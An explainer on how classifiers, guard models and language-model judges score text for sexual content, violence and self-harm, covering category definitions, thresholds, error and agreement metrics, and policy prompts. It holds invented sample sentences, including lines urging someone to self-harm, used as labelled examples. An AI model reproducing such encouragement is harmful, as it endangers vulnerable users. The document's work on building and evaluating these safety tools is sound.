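# Scoring text for sexual content, violence and self-harm with classifiers and language model judges

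## What it means to score text for sensitive content

Scoring text for sensitive content means using software to report whether a piece of writing belongs to a category such as sexual content, violence or self-harm, and often how serious the content is. This software is called an *evaluator*. Some evaluators are models trained on labelled examples. Others are general language models that receive written instructions and return a verdict. Both kinds rely on a *policy*, the written rules on what each category includes and excludes, but users cannot always see or change it.

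Social media platforms use evaluators mainly because of the volume of posts. As posts multiplied, platforms that had relied on outsourced or volunteer moderators turned to automated methods, according to *Sensitive Content Classification in Social Media* (Antypas, Sen and colleagues, 2024). Human moderators remained, with software sorting the posts they review. Microsoft's *Public Preview* (2023), which announced the Azure AI Content Safety service, presented severity scores as a way to limit and prioritise what moderators have to review.

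Chatbot companies run similar checks on conversations and sometimes act on the results outside the chat. OpenAI (2025) tells parents that, in rare cases, it may notify them when its system and trained reviewers detect possible signs of serious self-harm in a teenager's conversations.

Developers also run evaluators over the text they train language models on. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists "not safe for work" content among the material that automated filters removed from the training corpus. *Apertus* (2025) describes a multilingual model whose developers trained toxicity classifiers for nine languages and dropped the 5% of documents with the highest scores in each. Speed matters less when filtering training data than in a live chat. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of the Columbia Convening on openness and AI safety, suggests that a developer might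 run a small guard model in production and a much larger one offline.

The last common use is testing AI models. For its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI gave the model difficult conversations drawn from real use and measured how often the answers stayed within OpenAI's safety policy. It chose cases that earlier models had handled badly, so the error rates do not describe ordinary traffic.

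### What goes in

On a platform, the text to be scored is usually one post. With a chatbot, there are at least two texts to score, the user's request and the model's answer. *SalamahBench* (2026), a safety benchmark for Arabic language models, describes *guard models* that check the two separately. Guard models are language models fine-tuned to classify chatbot requests and answers. Some classify the answer once it is complete, while others classify it token by token (a token is a word or a piece of one) as the chatbot writes it.

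Judging the request and judging the answer give very different results, because a harmful request often gets a harmless reply. In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) put about 6,000 prompts to seven openly downloadable chatbots and had another language model label the 41,944 resulting pairs of prompt and answer. The source datasets labeled 53% of the prompts "malicious", but only 3.66% of the answers went along with a malicious aim. The two sets of labels agreed on 50.46% of the pairs. Part of the gap arises because "malicious" in two of the four source datasets meant a prompt injection, an attempt to override the chatbot's instructions, and not a request for something harmful. But the chatbots also differed from one another. At least one answered harmfully on 509 prompts, and all seven did so on only 18, so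 an operator cannot tell from a request's label what a particular chatbot will write.

A harmless answer can also trigger a flag. OpenAI warns in *Moderation*, a guide for developers, that a refusal may do so if it discusses the harmful content it declines to provide.

For self-harm, even a request and its answer together may not provide enough context to score the text correctly. The GPT-6 Astra tests include conversations about self-harm and violence. OpenAI writes that typically no single message in these conversations reveals the user's intent, though the conversation as a whole can make it clear. Even a very good evaluator would miss many of these cases if it scored one message at a time.

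### What comes out

The simplest output is a yes/no verdict, but most evaluators built as products return more. OpenAI's moderation model gives each text a *score* between 0 and 1 and a yes/no flag for every category, plus one overall flag. In OpenAI's sample result for a still from a war film, violence scores 0.86 and is flagged, while graphic violence scores 0.38 and is not.

An evaluator flags a text when the text's score is at or above a *threshold*, which may be set by the user or the supplier. According to *Test-Time Safety Alignment* (2026), OpenAI's thresholds are internal to the service and users cannot see them. Users can ignore the flags and apply their own threshold to the scores, but OpenAI cautions that such rules may need recalibration as it upgrades the underlying model. The 5% rule in *Apertus* instead fixes the share of documents to remove, and the threshold follows from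 that share, so a document with a given score might be removed in one language but kept in another.

Many evaluators also grade content by *severity level*. Microsoft's *Harm categories* rates text on a scale from 0 to 7, which customers can reduce to four levels. For self-harm, level 0 includes the idiom of killing yourself over a work project, and the top levels cover detailed instructions and glorification. A related Microsoft product has four levels (safe, low, medium and high), and customers choose the level at which filtering starts. Microsoft says the default is medium for text models that customers deploy through one of its services.

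Scores and severity levels are easy to confuse. OpenAI's score expresses the model's confidence that the content is present at all, whereas Microsoft's level is supposed to reflect how bad the consequences of showing it would be. A mild but unmistakable reference to self-harm should get a high score and a low level. Someone who treats 0.95 as "very severe" has misread the number. (Whether 0.95 really means right 95 times in 100 is a separate matter, called calibration.)

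Some guard models have a label between safe and unsafe. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, for example, uses "controversial" for cases whose safety depends on context or policy. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026) includes Qwen3Guard in its audit of training-data filters and guard models.

### Definitions of the categories

The definitions below come from OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026), which covers the company's current moderation model. The model has other categories, including hate, harassment and illicit advice, and one text can fall under several.

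| Category | What it covers |
|---|---|
| sexual | Content "meant to arouse sexual excitement", such as a description of sexual activity, and content that promotes sexual services. Sex education and wellness are outside it. |
| sexual/minors | Sexual content that includes anyone under 18. |
| violence | Content that "depicts death, violence, or physical injury". |
| violence/graphic | The same, in graphic detail. |
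| self-harm | Content that "promotes, encourages, or depicts acts of self-harm"; the examples are suicide, cutting and eating disorders. |
| self-harm/intent | Content in which the speaker expresses that they are engaging in self-harm or intend to. |
| self-harm/instructions | Content that encourages someone to perform acts of self-harm, or gives instructions or advice on how to do so. |

The verbs in these definitions largely determine what each category covers. The definition of sexual content depends on the text's purpose and exempts education. The definition of violence depends only on what the text depicts and has no exemption, so an accurate war report and a threat both qualify. The self-harm category includes both promoting and depicting self-harm, and only its subcategories distinguish a person in distress from a person urging someone else to self-harm.

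Other suppliers and researchers define these categories differently. Antypas and colleagues based their definitions on the community guidelines of several platforms. Their self-harm definition is close to OpenAI's but has no subcategories, and their sexual category includes pornographic "or other types of sexual content" without OpenAI's exemption for education. Microsoft defines self-harm as *language related to* physical actions intended to hurt or kill oneself. This covers almost any mention of self-harm, so only the severity level separates harmless text from dangerous text. Two evaluators can therefore disagree about whether a text counts as self-harm without either making a mistake.

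The table illustrates the differences with five invented texts, scored by hand using OpenAI's written definitions and Microsoft's four levels. The actual products might score them differently.

| Kind of text | Example | OpenAI's categories | Microsoft's level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | "I've started hurting myself again and I haven't told anyone." | self-harm/intent | low, arguably medium |
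| News report | "The coroner found that the student, who was 19, had taken his own life in March." | self-harm, if reporting counts as depicting | safe |
| Scene in a novel | "By morning there were new cuts on Anna's arm, and she wore long sleeves to breakfast." | self-harm | low |
| Prevention advice | "If a friend talks about suicide, ask them about it directly, stay with them and help them call a crisis line." | none | safe |
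| Encouragement | "You keep talking about hurting yourself. Stop talking and do it." | self-harm, self-harm/instructions | medium |

Microsoft lists personal experiences of self-harm under both low and medium severity, so two careful readers could grade the disclosure differently. At a medium threshold it may well pass unfiltered. That is reasonable if the aim is to decide what other people should see, since the sentence is unlikely to hurt a reader. But a chatbot operator who wants to notice users in danger needs it to be flagged, because its author is the only one of the five who needs help.

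### Two kinds of evaluator

A *trained classifier* learns its categories from labelled examples, and those categories are fixed once training ends. OpenAI's moderation model and Microsoft's filters work this way. The user sends text and receives scores or labels for the categories the developer chose. A platform that defines self-harm more narrowly than the developer does has to adjust thresholds, add its own rules, or collect new labels and retrain.

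A *language model judge* is a general or policy-reading language model that someone prompts to give a verdict. Mishra and colleagues labeled their answers by asking Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite only whether each answer complied with a malicious intent. Other models are made specifically for judging. In *Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard*, OpenAI recommends these models for classifying content against a policy that the user provides, and advises against using them as chatbots. With a judge, the platform with the narrower idea of self-harm can put its definition in the prompt.

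Guard models can fall between classifiers and language model judges. Developers fine-tune them on labelled examples, but some, such as Meta's Llama Guard, take their list of categories from the prompt, so a user can edit the list without retraining the model.

### Measuring errors

Researchers test an evaluator of either kind by comparing its verdicts with *gold labels*, the one answer per text that they treat as correct. The *false-alarm rate* is the share of harmless texts that the evaluator flags, and the *miss rate* is the share of harmful texts that it fails to flag. *Recall* is the share of harmful texts that it flags, so recall and miss rate add up to one. *Precision* is the share of flagged texts that are harmful.

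An evaluator's precision depends heavily on how rare the harmful content is. Suppose that 300 of 10,000 posts contain self-harm. Antypas and colleagues found the same 3% share among 8,000 tweets, but they had gathered those tweets with keywords, so ordinary traffic probably contains less. An evaluator with a miss rate of 20% and a false-alarm rate of 5% catches 240 of the 300 and wrongly flags 485 of the 9,700 harmless posts. Its recall is 0.80, but its precision is 240 out of 725, or 0.33, so about two in three flags are wrong despite the low false-alarm rate.

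Plain accuracy hides all of this. The evaluator in the example is right on 94.6% of posts, and one that never flagged anything would be right on 97%. Google makes the same point in its teaching material with a class that appears 1% of the time, where a model that always answers "no" is 99% accurate and useless. Researchers therefore often report *F1*, the harmonic mean of precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

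F1 is low whenever either component is low. In the example it is 0.47.

All these figures assume a particular threshold. A lower one catches more harmful posts but raises more false alarms. To compare evaluators without choosing a threshold, researchers use the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which summarises precision across all levels of recall. A perfect evaluator scores 1, and one that guesses at random scores close to the share of items that are harmful. OpenAI reports that its moderation model scored 0.950 for sexual content, 0.875 for violence and 0.841 for self-harm in tests at its release in September 2024. Within self-harm, it scored 0.826 for intent and 0.673 for instructions.

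Low precision can be acceptable when missing a harmful document is worse than flagging a benign one. For *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), researchers used a safety classifier to find harmful training documents and attach written reflections to them. When they audited 975 documents that the classifier had rated severe, 2.7% were severe and 61% were benign, with source code and safety data sheets among the typical false alarms. They accepted this because a false alarm only added a needless reflection, while a missed document got none. The researchers acknowledge that their audit did not measure how many harmful documents the classifier missed, which would require checking documents it had not flagged.

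### Measuring agreement

Gold labels usually come from people, who can disagree, so researchers also need to measure how much two raters agree. The raw percentage of items they agree on is misleading for the same reason that accuracy is. If both raters flag very little, they will agree on most items even if neither has read the text.

*Cohen's kappa* corrects for this. *Inter-Coder Agreement in One-to-Many Classification* gives the formula:

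κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Pₒ is the share of items on which the raters agree. Pₑ is the share on which they would be expected to agree by chance if each rater kept their own flagging rate but assigned flags at random. As *Measuring agreement among several raters* explains, a kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a negative value means agreement below chance.

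If two raters read the same 100 posts and each flag 3 as harmful, with no overlap, they disagree on 6 posts and agree on 94, so the observed agreement Pₒ is 0.94. By chance, both would flag a given post with probability 0.03 × 0.03 = 0.0009, and both would pass it with probability 0.97 × 0.97 = 0.9409, so the chance agreement Pₑ is 0.9418. Kappa is then (0.94 − 0.9418) / (1 − 0.9418), or about −0.03. If each rater had flagged 50 posts and they had disagreed on 6, the observed agreement would still be 0.94, but kappa would be 0.88.

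Real data usually fall between these cases. Two human annotators checked 1,050 answers for Mishra and colleagues and agreed on 92.57% of them. One flagged 161 answers and the other flagged 103, so chance agreement is about 78% and kappa is 0.66.

Kappa depends on how chance agreement is defined. *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics* describes several definitions. The simplest assumes that each rater tosses a fair coin, which sets Pₑ at 0.5 whatever the raters' flagging rates. On that definition, the raters with 3 flags each get 0.88 instead of −0.03. Some researchers prefer measures of this type for rare categories because, they argue, ordinary kappa gives raters low scores merely because the content they are looking for is rare. But −0.03 is a much better description if the question is whether two people can find the same self-harm posts.

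*Krippendorff's alpha* is one minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011) shows how to calculate it for any number of raters, with missing answers, and for ordered grades. It suits severity levels because it can count a disagreement between "safe" and "high" as worse than one between "low" and "medium". For the two raters above, alpha is about −0.026, almost the same as kappa. Antypas and colleagues, with at least three raters per tweet, report an alpha of 0.56 on whether a tweet was sensitive at all and 0.49 across their separate categories. Both are well short of perfect agreement, but the researchers consider them in line with or better than earlier work on similar content.

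### Four views of how to score

One view is that developers should set the categories in advance and train a classifier on many labelled examples, which gives fast, repeatable scores that outsiders can test. Another is that a general language model should be given the written policy and apply it to each text, so that changing the policy only requires rewording it. A third view is that raters often disagree for good reasons, so evaluators should report the spread of their judgements, which a single gold label hides. A fourth is that the category also depends on who writes the text, to whom and why, since the same sentence can be a quotation, a plea for help or an incitement.

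## The case for fixed categories and a trained classifier

A busy service has to score every message, often before anyone reads it, and a small classifier can do this quickly and cheaply. OpenAI wrote that "traditional classifiers can have high performance, with low latency and operating cost" even while announcing a competing kind of evaluator in *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025). *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification* (2026) compares prompted language models with fine-tuned encoders, which are small models that output a label without generating text. The encoders were at least as accurate on every benchmark and cost one to two orders of magnitude less to run. The comparison covered text classification in general, with fixed labels.

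A classifier whose weights do not change also gives the same text the same score every time. An operator can run it over last month's posts, see how many a threshold of 0.6 would have flagged, and adjust the threshold until reviewers can handle the volume. Each category can have its own threshold, such as a low one for self-harm and a high one for violence. But none of this helps if the scores are wrong, so people who build classifiers put most of their effort into the labels.

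### How OpenAI built its 2022 classifier

*A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes OpenAI's whole process for building a content classifier. The model is out of date, but OpenAI still refers developers to the paper for details of how it collects and labels data.

The team started with a taxonomy of five main categories (sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm and harassment), most of which had graded subcategories. The sexual subcategories ranged from medical and educational material, which the classifier was supposed to let through, to sexual content involving minors. Neutral depictions of violence in context were also acceptable, so the violence category was narrower than OpenAI's current definition. The subcategories were partly meant to help the annotators, who disagreed less when there was a subcategory for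 borderline text.

Annotators with vague labelling instructions fall back on their own judgement, and the model learns poorly from the inconsistent labels that result. The team therefore held regular sessions to discuss ambiguous cases and texts that outside annotators and OpenAI's own auditors had labelled differently, then rewrote the instructions with more examples.

To check the labels, the team first audited texts at random. They learned little, because nearly all the texts were harmless and auditors and annotators usually agreed. For each category, auditors then checked 10 texts that annotators had labelled harmful and 10 that the model had scored above 0.5. The auditors found harmless texts with harmful labels in the first group, and harmful texts that annotators had missed in the second. The team then calculated F1 for the annotators, treating the auditors' answers as correct. Twenty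 texts per category is a small sample, but the team repeated the audits regularly.

The team also used the model to find labelling mistakes. They split the training data in half, trained a model on each half and had it score the other. They flagged texts where a model's prediction contradicted the existing label, then audited some of them. If more than 30% of the audited texts were mislabelled, annotators went through all the flagged texts again.

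Self-harm was a further problem because only 0.04% of the user prompts the team sampled contained any. The team therefore used *active learning*, in which the current model helps choose the texts that people label next. They drew some texts at random, some from those the model scored highly, and some from those it scored close to 0.5, where it was least certain. In an experiment, they chose about 2,000 texts per round from a pool of 500,000. Batches chosen at random contained 0.09% self-harm (about 2 texts), while those chosen with active learning contained 1.85% (about 37). The share rose from 0.48% to 9.92% for violence and from 1.49% to 25.53% for sexual content.

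Active learning can miss the same text that the model misses. If the model gives some style of self-harm writing a score near zero, annotators will see that style only in the random draw, which contains very little self-harm of any style.

The team could not find suitable public data on self-harm for the first version of the classifier, so they had GPT-3 write some. They specified details such as the narrator, the type of text and a random word to include, and told GPT-3 to avoid the phrase "self-harm". Later they used synthetic text to correct a bias, because early versions had classified the words "black women." as hateful with high confidence. They wrote sentence templates and filled in the subject with either a group of people or an object, such as a black blanket. Adding 69,000 of these examples raised the AUPRC for hate from 0.417 to 0.551. However, performance fell when they added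 a large amount of synthetic text without checking its labels.

The team built the final model by replacing the last layer of a small GPT model with eight separate outputs. Each output scores one of the main categories or one of the three most severe subcategories.

The best evidence for careful labelling comes from a test of different training sets on OpenAI's traffic. With about 90,000 public examples, the model's AUPRC for self-harm was 0.063, which is close to useless. Adding 69,000 synthetic examples raised it to 0.086, and adding 60,000 labelled texts from OpenAI's traffic raised it to 0.621. A training method that reduces the difference between public data and real traffic raised the score from 0.063 to 0.281 with public data alone, but only from 0.621 to 0.632 once the labelled traffic was included. A company without that much traffic, or without the money to label it, would struggle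 to repeat this result.

### OpenAI's current model

OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* (2024) describes the company's current moderation model, which is based on GPT-4o, a much larger model than the 2022 classifier used. The training process OpenAI describes is similar, with de-identified real-world data, active learning, expert annotation and targeted synthetic data. The company reports a 42% improvement over the previous model on an internal test in 40 languages, with gains in 98% of them. Languages other than English were a weak point of the 2022 classifier, whose training data was only about 5% non-English.

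OpenAI published AUPRC figures for both models on public data labelled with its own categories:

| Category | 2022 model | Current model |
|---|---|---|
| sexual | 0.970 | 0.950 |
| sexual/minors | 0.764 | 0.872 |
| violence | 0.737 | 0.875 |
| violence/graphic | 0.606 | 0.822 |
| self-harm | 0.807 | 0.841 |
| self-harm/intent | not a category | 0.826 |
| self-harm/instructions | not a category | 0.673 |

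The comparison is rough because OpenAI changed some definitions in between. Scores improved the most for violence and were already close to the maximum for sexual content. The weakest result is for self-harm instructions, where a miss could do the most damage. OpenAI notes that the figures for the current model do not cover newer datasets. The model is still in service, and the code examples in OpenAI's developer guide pair the company's moderation endpoint with GPT-6.2 Astra.

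### How a guard model turns a language model into a classifier

In *Llama Guard*, Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) trained Llama 2, a general language model with 7 billion parameters, to answer in a fixed format. The prompt contains a numbered list of categories with descriptions, the conversation, an instruction to judge either the user or the chatbot, and the required answer format. The model then writes either "safe" or "unsafe", and adds a line after "unsafe" with the codes of the violated categories, such as O3 for the third on the list.

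A language model judge's score comes from the first word of its answer. Before the model writes anything, it calculates a probability for every token that could come next. "Safe" and "unsafe" are single tokens in Llama 2's vocabulary, so the probability of "unsafe" can serve as a score between 0 and 1, and the operator can set a threshold on it. To get a score for self-harm alone, the operator puts only that category in the prompt. Scoring six categories separately therefore takes six runs, whereas OpenAI's classifier produces all its scores in one.

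Inan and colleagues wanted the model to judge by the list it was given rather than by categories it had memorised. In some training examples, they deleted the violated categories from the list and changed the correct answer to "safe". They also shuffled the category numbers.

Their dataset was small, with 13,997 pairs of prompts and answers labelled by Meta's in-house red team, which usually probes models for weaknesses. Only 89 of the prompts concerned suicide or self-harm. The researchers kept a quarter of the data for testing, so the reported AUPRC of 0.842 for self-harm prompts is based on roughly 22 examples.

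On this test set Llama Guard scored 0.945 for prompts overall, and the OpenAI moderation model of the time scored 0.764. On OpenAI's public test set of 1,680 texts, Llama Guard scored 0.847 and OpenAI's model scored 0.856. Each classifier did better on the data labelled according to its own policy. Markov and colleagues had seen the same pattern when Perspective API, Google's toxicity classifier, outperformed theirs on data from Perspective's makers. To find out which classifier is better for a particular platform, a developer has to test them on texts labelled under that platform's rules.

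Meta has since released several more versions. According to NVIDIA's model card, *meta / llama-guard-4-12b*, Meta made Llama Guard 4 by cutting down Llama 4 Scout, whose expert layers each have sixteen specialised "expert" components and one shared component. Meta kept only the shared components and then trained the smaller model for safety classification.

### Guard models with a middle level

Qwen3Guard has a middle level labelled "controversial", and NVIDIA's Nemotron Safety Guard has one that *Defensive M2S* (2026) gives as "Needs Caution". The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) says that Alibaba's Qwen team had noticed that changing the ratio of safe to unsafe training examples made a model stricter or more lenient about borderline texts. So they split their training data in two and trained both strict and lenient models on each half. They used the models trained on one half to label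 the other, and changed the label to "controversial" wherever the strict and lenient models disagreed.

The label therefore marks texts whose classification depends on how strict the model is. It is not based on a survey of whether people found the texts controversial. An operator can count these texts as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode), which works much like choosing between two preset thresholds.

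The choice of mode has a large effect on the score, and the better mode depends on the benchmark. On the Aegis benchmark, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard has an F1 of 91.4 (out of 100) in strict mode and 76.0 in loose mode. On OpenAI's public test set, it gets 68.8 in strict mode and 81.3 in loose mode. The Qwen team attributes the reversal to the benchmarks' different policies, since Aegis is strict about borderline requests and OpenAI's set is permissive.

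It also makes the headline result look better than it is. The team reports an average F1 of 90.0 over seven English prompt benchmarks, ahead of 87.0 for PolyGuard, the best competitor, and 75.9 for Llama Guard 4. But that average uses whichever mode did better on each benchmark. Using either mode throughout gives an average of about 86, slightly below PolyGuard. An operator can also choose the better mode, but needs some labelled examples to find out which one suits the platform.

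Qwen3Guard had over 1.19 million training examples, far more than Llama Guard. People labelled some of them. Several Qwen models voted on the rest, and their labels reached an F1 above 0.9 against a human-labelled sample. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *ExpGuard*, used a similar method for a guard model covering finance, medicine and law. Three language models from different companies labelled each text, and the researchers kept it only if at least two chose the same category. Because these classifiers learn largely from the labels of language model judges, they can also learn the judges' mistakes. But Choi and colleagues had experts label their test set of 2,275 examples, which helps avoid grading the classifier with the same kind of labels it learned from.

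The categories are also less fixed than they used to be. *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026) presents a guard model with a built-in list of categories that operators can extend, narrow or replace when they run it.

### Speed and accuracy against general models

*BELLS-O* (2026) tests guard models and general language models on the same moderation tasks. The 8-billion-parameter guard model Qwen3Guard, in strict mode, detected 94.9% of harmful user requests and took less than 250 milliseconds. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, a general model, detected 93.5% and took 724 milliseconds. Both had false alarm rates below 1%. The difference of 1.4 percentage points in detection is a weak argument for a specialised model, so the case rests mostly on speed, and *BELLS-O* cautions that better server software could narrow the speed gap.

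Guard models are slow without specialised chips. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026) says they take seconds to respond on ordinary processors, and uses Llama Guard 3 as the teacher for smaller classifiers that can run on those processors. *GLiNER Guard* (2026) argues for compact encoders that need little enough computation to check everything. It recommends using them as a first filter alongside larger models, which still do better on chatbot answers, some languages and ambiguous texts.

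In October 2025, OpenAI announced gpt-oss-safeguard, a language model that reasons from a written policy, but said that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of carefully labelled examples can still be more accurate. It suggested that training a dedicated classifier may be worth the time for more complex risks. The statement is credible because a company has little reason to invent a weakness in its own new product. But OpenAI gave no figures for the comparison, so outsiders can't tell how large the advantage is or in which categories it appears.

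Labels in that quantity are also hard to collect. At the rates Markov and colleagues found, annotators would have to read about 1.1 million random texts to find 1,000 examples of self-harm, or about 54,000 texts with active learning. If the policy changes, they have to redo some of that work because, as OpenAI points out, a trained classifier learns the policy only indirectly, from the labels.

For self-harm, OpenAI itself compromises by running small, fast classifiers with high recall over the traffic and passing the texts they flag to a slower reasoning model. False alarms use some computing time at the second stage, but texts that the classifiers miss never reach the reasoning model.

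### What happened with Perspective API

Perspective API is the longest-running public test of this view. Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, has offered it since 2017 as a free service that scores short texts for toxicity. At its peak it handled 500 million requests a day. Toxicity is a different category from sexual content or self-harm, but Perspective has the fast responses, numerical scores and adjustable thresholds that supporters of trained classifiers value. It shuts down on 31 December 2026. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives lower demand for a standalone tool as one reason, and offers no direct help with migration.

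Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye Perspective API*, examined 241 papers that used or studied the service. In 83 of them, Perspective was a system to be tested or compared with others. In another 140 it was the measuring instrument: researchers used it to study online discussion, to filter training data or to grade language models. (The remaining 18 were critiques.)

Many of these researchers made claims that the tool could not support. Jigsaw defined a toxic comment as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable one that is likely to make people leave a discussion. Some papers used the score to measure hate speech, political incivility or the safety of language models without mentioning the difference. In one later check on tweets from members of the US Congress, Perspective's best F1 for incivility across all thresholds was 0.33. Tuning the threshold cannot turn a toxicity score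 into a measure of incivility. Even the training labels did not quite match the published definition, because annotators could mark a rude comment as toxic even if it was unlikely to make people leave.

Perspective's scores were also not repeatable over time, though repeatability is supposed to be a strength of classifiers. Jigsaw retrained the model without giving users version numbers or a list of changes. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (2023) reports updates that seemed to come with no formal notice. Hartmann and colleagues cite a test in which a later version of Perspective rescored RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of text openings that researchers use to see whether language models continue them in a toxic way. About 10,000 prompts went from toxic to non-toxic and 232 went the other way, a net fall of 49% in the number labelled toxic.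 The new scores also changed the ranking of 37 language models on a toxicity benchmark. A researcher comparing a new model with an old published result could have mistaken an update to Perspective for an improvement in the new model's safety.

Because so many people relied on one classifier, Perspective, its errors also became hard to notice. Developers used it to filter their training data, label training examples, and grade the resulting models. Perspective flagged African-American English and harmless mentions of gay people too often. A model that learned these errors would still score well when Perspective graded it.

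Hartmann and colleagues point out that Perspective's long list of known faults does not show it was worse than tools nobody could inspect, because Jigsaw published far more about its model than most competitors did, including evidence of its biases. In tests on real-world hate speech, Perspective performed very poorly but still beat academic models.

### Open weights and published versions

Supporters of trained classifiers can reply that much of this was a failure of management. If Jigsaw had numbered its versions and released the weights, researchers could have kept using the 2020 model to compare new results with those from 2020, and the shutdown would matter much less. When Inan and colleagues released Llama Guard's weights, they made the related argument that users could neither adapt the existing moderation services nor run them on their own. Hartmann and colleagues accept part of this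 reply. They recommend open-weight models with clear versions instead of closed services until researchers have an instrument that they govern themselves. They have also released Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts as a fixed record.

By that standard, they criticise OpenAI's moderation service because the name "omni-moderation-latest" can point to a different model after an update. This is a little harsh, since OpenAI also lists the current model under a dated name, omni-moderation-2024-09-26, so users can at least tell which version the published test results are for. But the weights are closed, and OpenAI could withdraw the model as Jigsaw is withdrawing Perspective. In 2024 OpenAI promised that scores would be significantly more consistent across future versions, though it still tells developers in its guide to expect some recalibration.

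A classifier with open weights can still use a bad definition. Detoxify, a widely used open alternative to Perspective, was trained on data that Jigsaw had released and inherited Jigsaw's idea of toxicity. Its documentation warns that it scores profanity as toxic "regardless of the tone or the intent of the author". Guard models let users supply a better definition, but the results then depend on the prompt too, and Hartmann and colleagues observe that people track prompt versions no more carefully than Jigsaw tracked versions of its models. To repeat a Llama Guard result, a researcher needs the exact category list as well as the weights.

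A frozen classifier also goes out of date as slurs and coded language change, so Jigsaw had a good reason to retrain Perspective. Platforms need a version that recognises current slang, but a supplier that also wants to serve researchers who need the old version to track a trend over several years has to keep it available after releasing new ones.

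## The case for a language model that reads a written policy

A platform that bans encouragement of self-harm starts with a written rule. To enforce it with a trained classifier, the platform pays people to label thousands of texts according to the rule and hopes the classifier can learn the rule from their labels. Supporters of language model judges argue that the judge should read the rule itself, so that a platform that wants to change the rule only has to edit a document.

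Dave Willner, a former head of trust and safety at OpenAI, argues for this approach in *AI is Removing Bottlenecks to Effective Content Moderation at Scale* (2026). He describes organisations that write a new standard and then wait months for new data and a new model. He reports building an evaluator for requests to undress or sexualise real people in about an hour, using examples from X. He had not tried it on a second dataset and expected it to do somewhat worse there. Willner has a commercial interest, since he co-founded Zentropi, whose evaluators work this way.

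OpenAI recommends this approach when a harm is new or changing, or when a platform has too few examples to train a classifier. A video game forum, for instance, could write a rule about posts that discuss cheating, a category few suppliers are likely to offer. Communities with opposite rules could share one model. Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues acknowledge in *CoPE* (2025), the paper on Zentropi's first model, that a government could also use such a model to find and remove political speech.

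### The parts of a judge prompt

OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), which the company prepared with ROOST, an organisation that develops open-source safety tools, recommends four parts for a policy: instructions, definitions, criteria and examples. The operator sends the policy as the system message (the standing instructions to the model) and the text as the user's message. Here is an invented policy for a public forum, laid out this way:

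| Part | Wording |
|---|---|
| Role and task | You label posts on a public forum. Decide whether the post violates the self-harm policy below. |
| Definitions | *Self-harm*: deliberately injuring or killing oneself. *Encouragement*: urging, daring or advising another person to self-harm. *Instructions*: details that would help someone to self-harm. |
| Violates (1) | Encouragement or instructions. |
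| Allowed (0) | Personal experiences, news, fiction and prevention advice, unless they contain encouragement or instructions. |
| Borderline examples | "I stopped hurting myself in June and some days I miss it." (0) "Nobody would blame you for hurting yourself. Go ahead." (1) |
| Text | The post goes here. |
| Output format | Return 1 if the post violates the policy and 0 if it does not. Return nothing else. |

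The guide advises against words such as "generally" and "usually", and suggests sending ambiguous cases to a person. If two rules can conflict, the policy should state which one takes precedence. OpenAI's early tests suggested that the best policy length is 400 to 600 tokens, although the model can give reasonable answers with policies of about 10,000 tokens. Putting several policies in one prompt lowers accuracy slightly but meaningfully.

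Suppose a chatbot operator wants to notice users in danger. The operator keeps the definition of self-harm but replaces the criteria with a single rule: return 1 if the writer reports harming themselves or intending to. The table shows the results of applying both policies by hand to the five example texts from the first section. A language model judge might answer differently.

| Text | Forum policy | Chatbot operator's policy |
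|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | 0 | 1 |
| News report | 0 | 0 |
| Scene in a novel | 0 | 0 |
| Prevention advice | 0 | 0 |
| Encouragement | 1 | 0 |

Each policy flags a different text. OpenAI's trained classifier could handle the operator's policy too, because it has a separate category for self-harm intent. But a forum might allow accounts of recovery and remove accounts of current self-harm, and the classifier has no category for that distinction. With a language model judge, the forum would only need to add one sentence to its policy.

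### Reading a verdict or a score

With the output format above, software only has to check for a 1 or a 0. Mozilla.ai's documentation page *gpt-oss-safeguard* describes a similar format, in which an added instruction makes the reply end in "VIOLATION" or "SAFE". Operators can also ask for the number of the rule the text broke, or for a short justification. OpenAI claims that the model reasons more carefully when it has to justify its answer. But moderators should treat the reasoning with some caution, because OpenAI warns that it can contain invented material, including language that does not reflect the policy the model received.

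To get a score instead of a verdict, an operator can use the token probabilities, as with Llama Guard. Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues (2026), in *Shieldstral*, give the formula for a small policy-reading model from the French company Mistral. The model assigns a raw number, z, to every token that could come next. The score uses only the numbers for "yes" and "no":

s = exp(z_yes) / (exp(z_yes) + exp(z_no))

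If "yes" gets 1.2 and "no" gets −0.3, the score is 1 / (1 + exp(−1.5)), or about 0.82. The researchers flag a text at 0.5, but an operator could choose another threshold. Thresholds can go out of date, as they do with a trained classifier. Zentropi's *CoPE-B-A4B*, the model card for the company's second model, warns that its scores are more confident on average than the first model's, so customers have to recalibrate.

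### Revising the policy

A policy that seems clear to its author can still produce wrong labels. The usual remedy is to compare the judge's labels with experts' labels on a small set of texts and examine every mismatch. The error may be in the expert's label, the wording of the policy or the model.

Suppose the forum's judge passes a post telling someone that everyone would be better off without them. The experts labelled it harmful, but it does not literally urge, dare or advise anyone to do anything. The policy's author adds "telling people that others would be better off without them" to the definition of encouragement. The judge might then also flag a user who wrote "everyone would be better off without me", so the author has to limit the rule to statements about another person. Because a correction can cause new mistakes, the author should rerun the judge on the whole set of labelled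 posts after each change.

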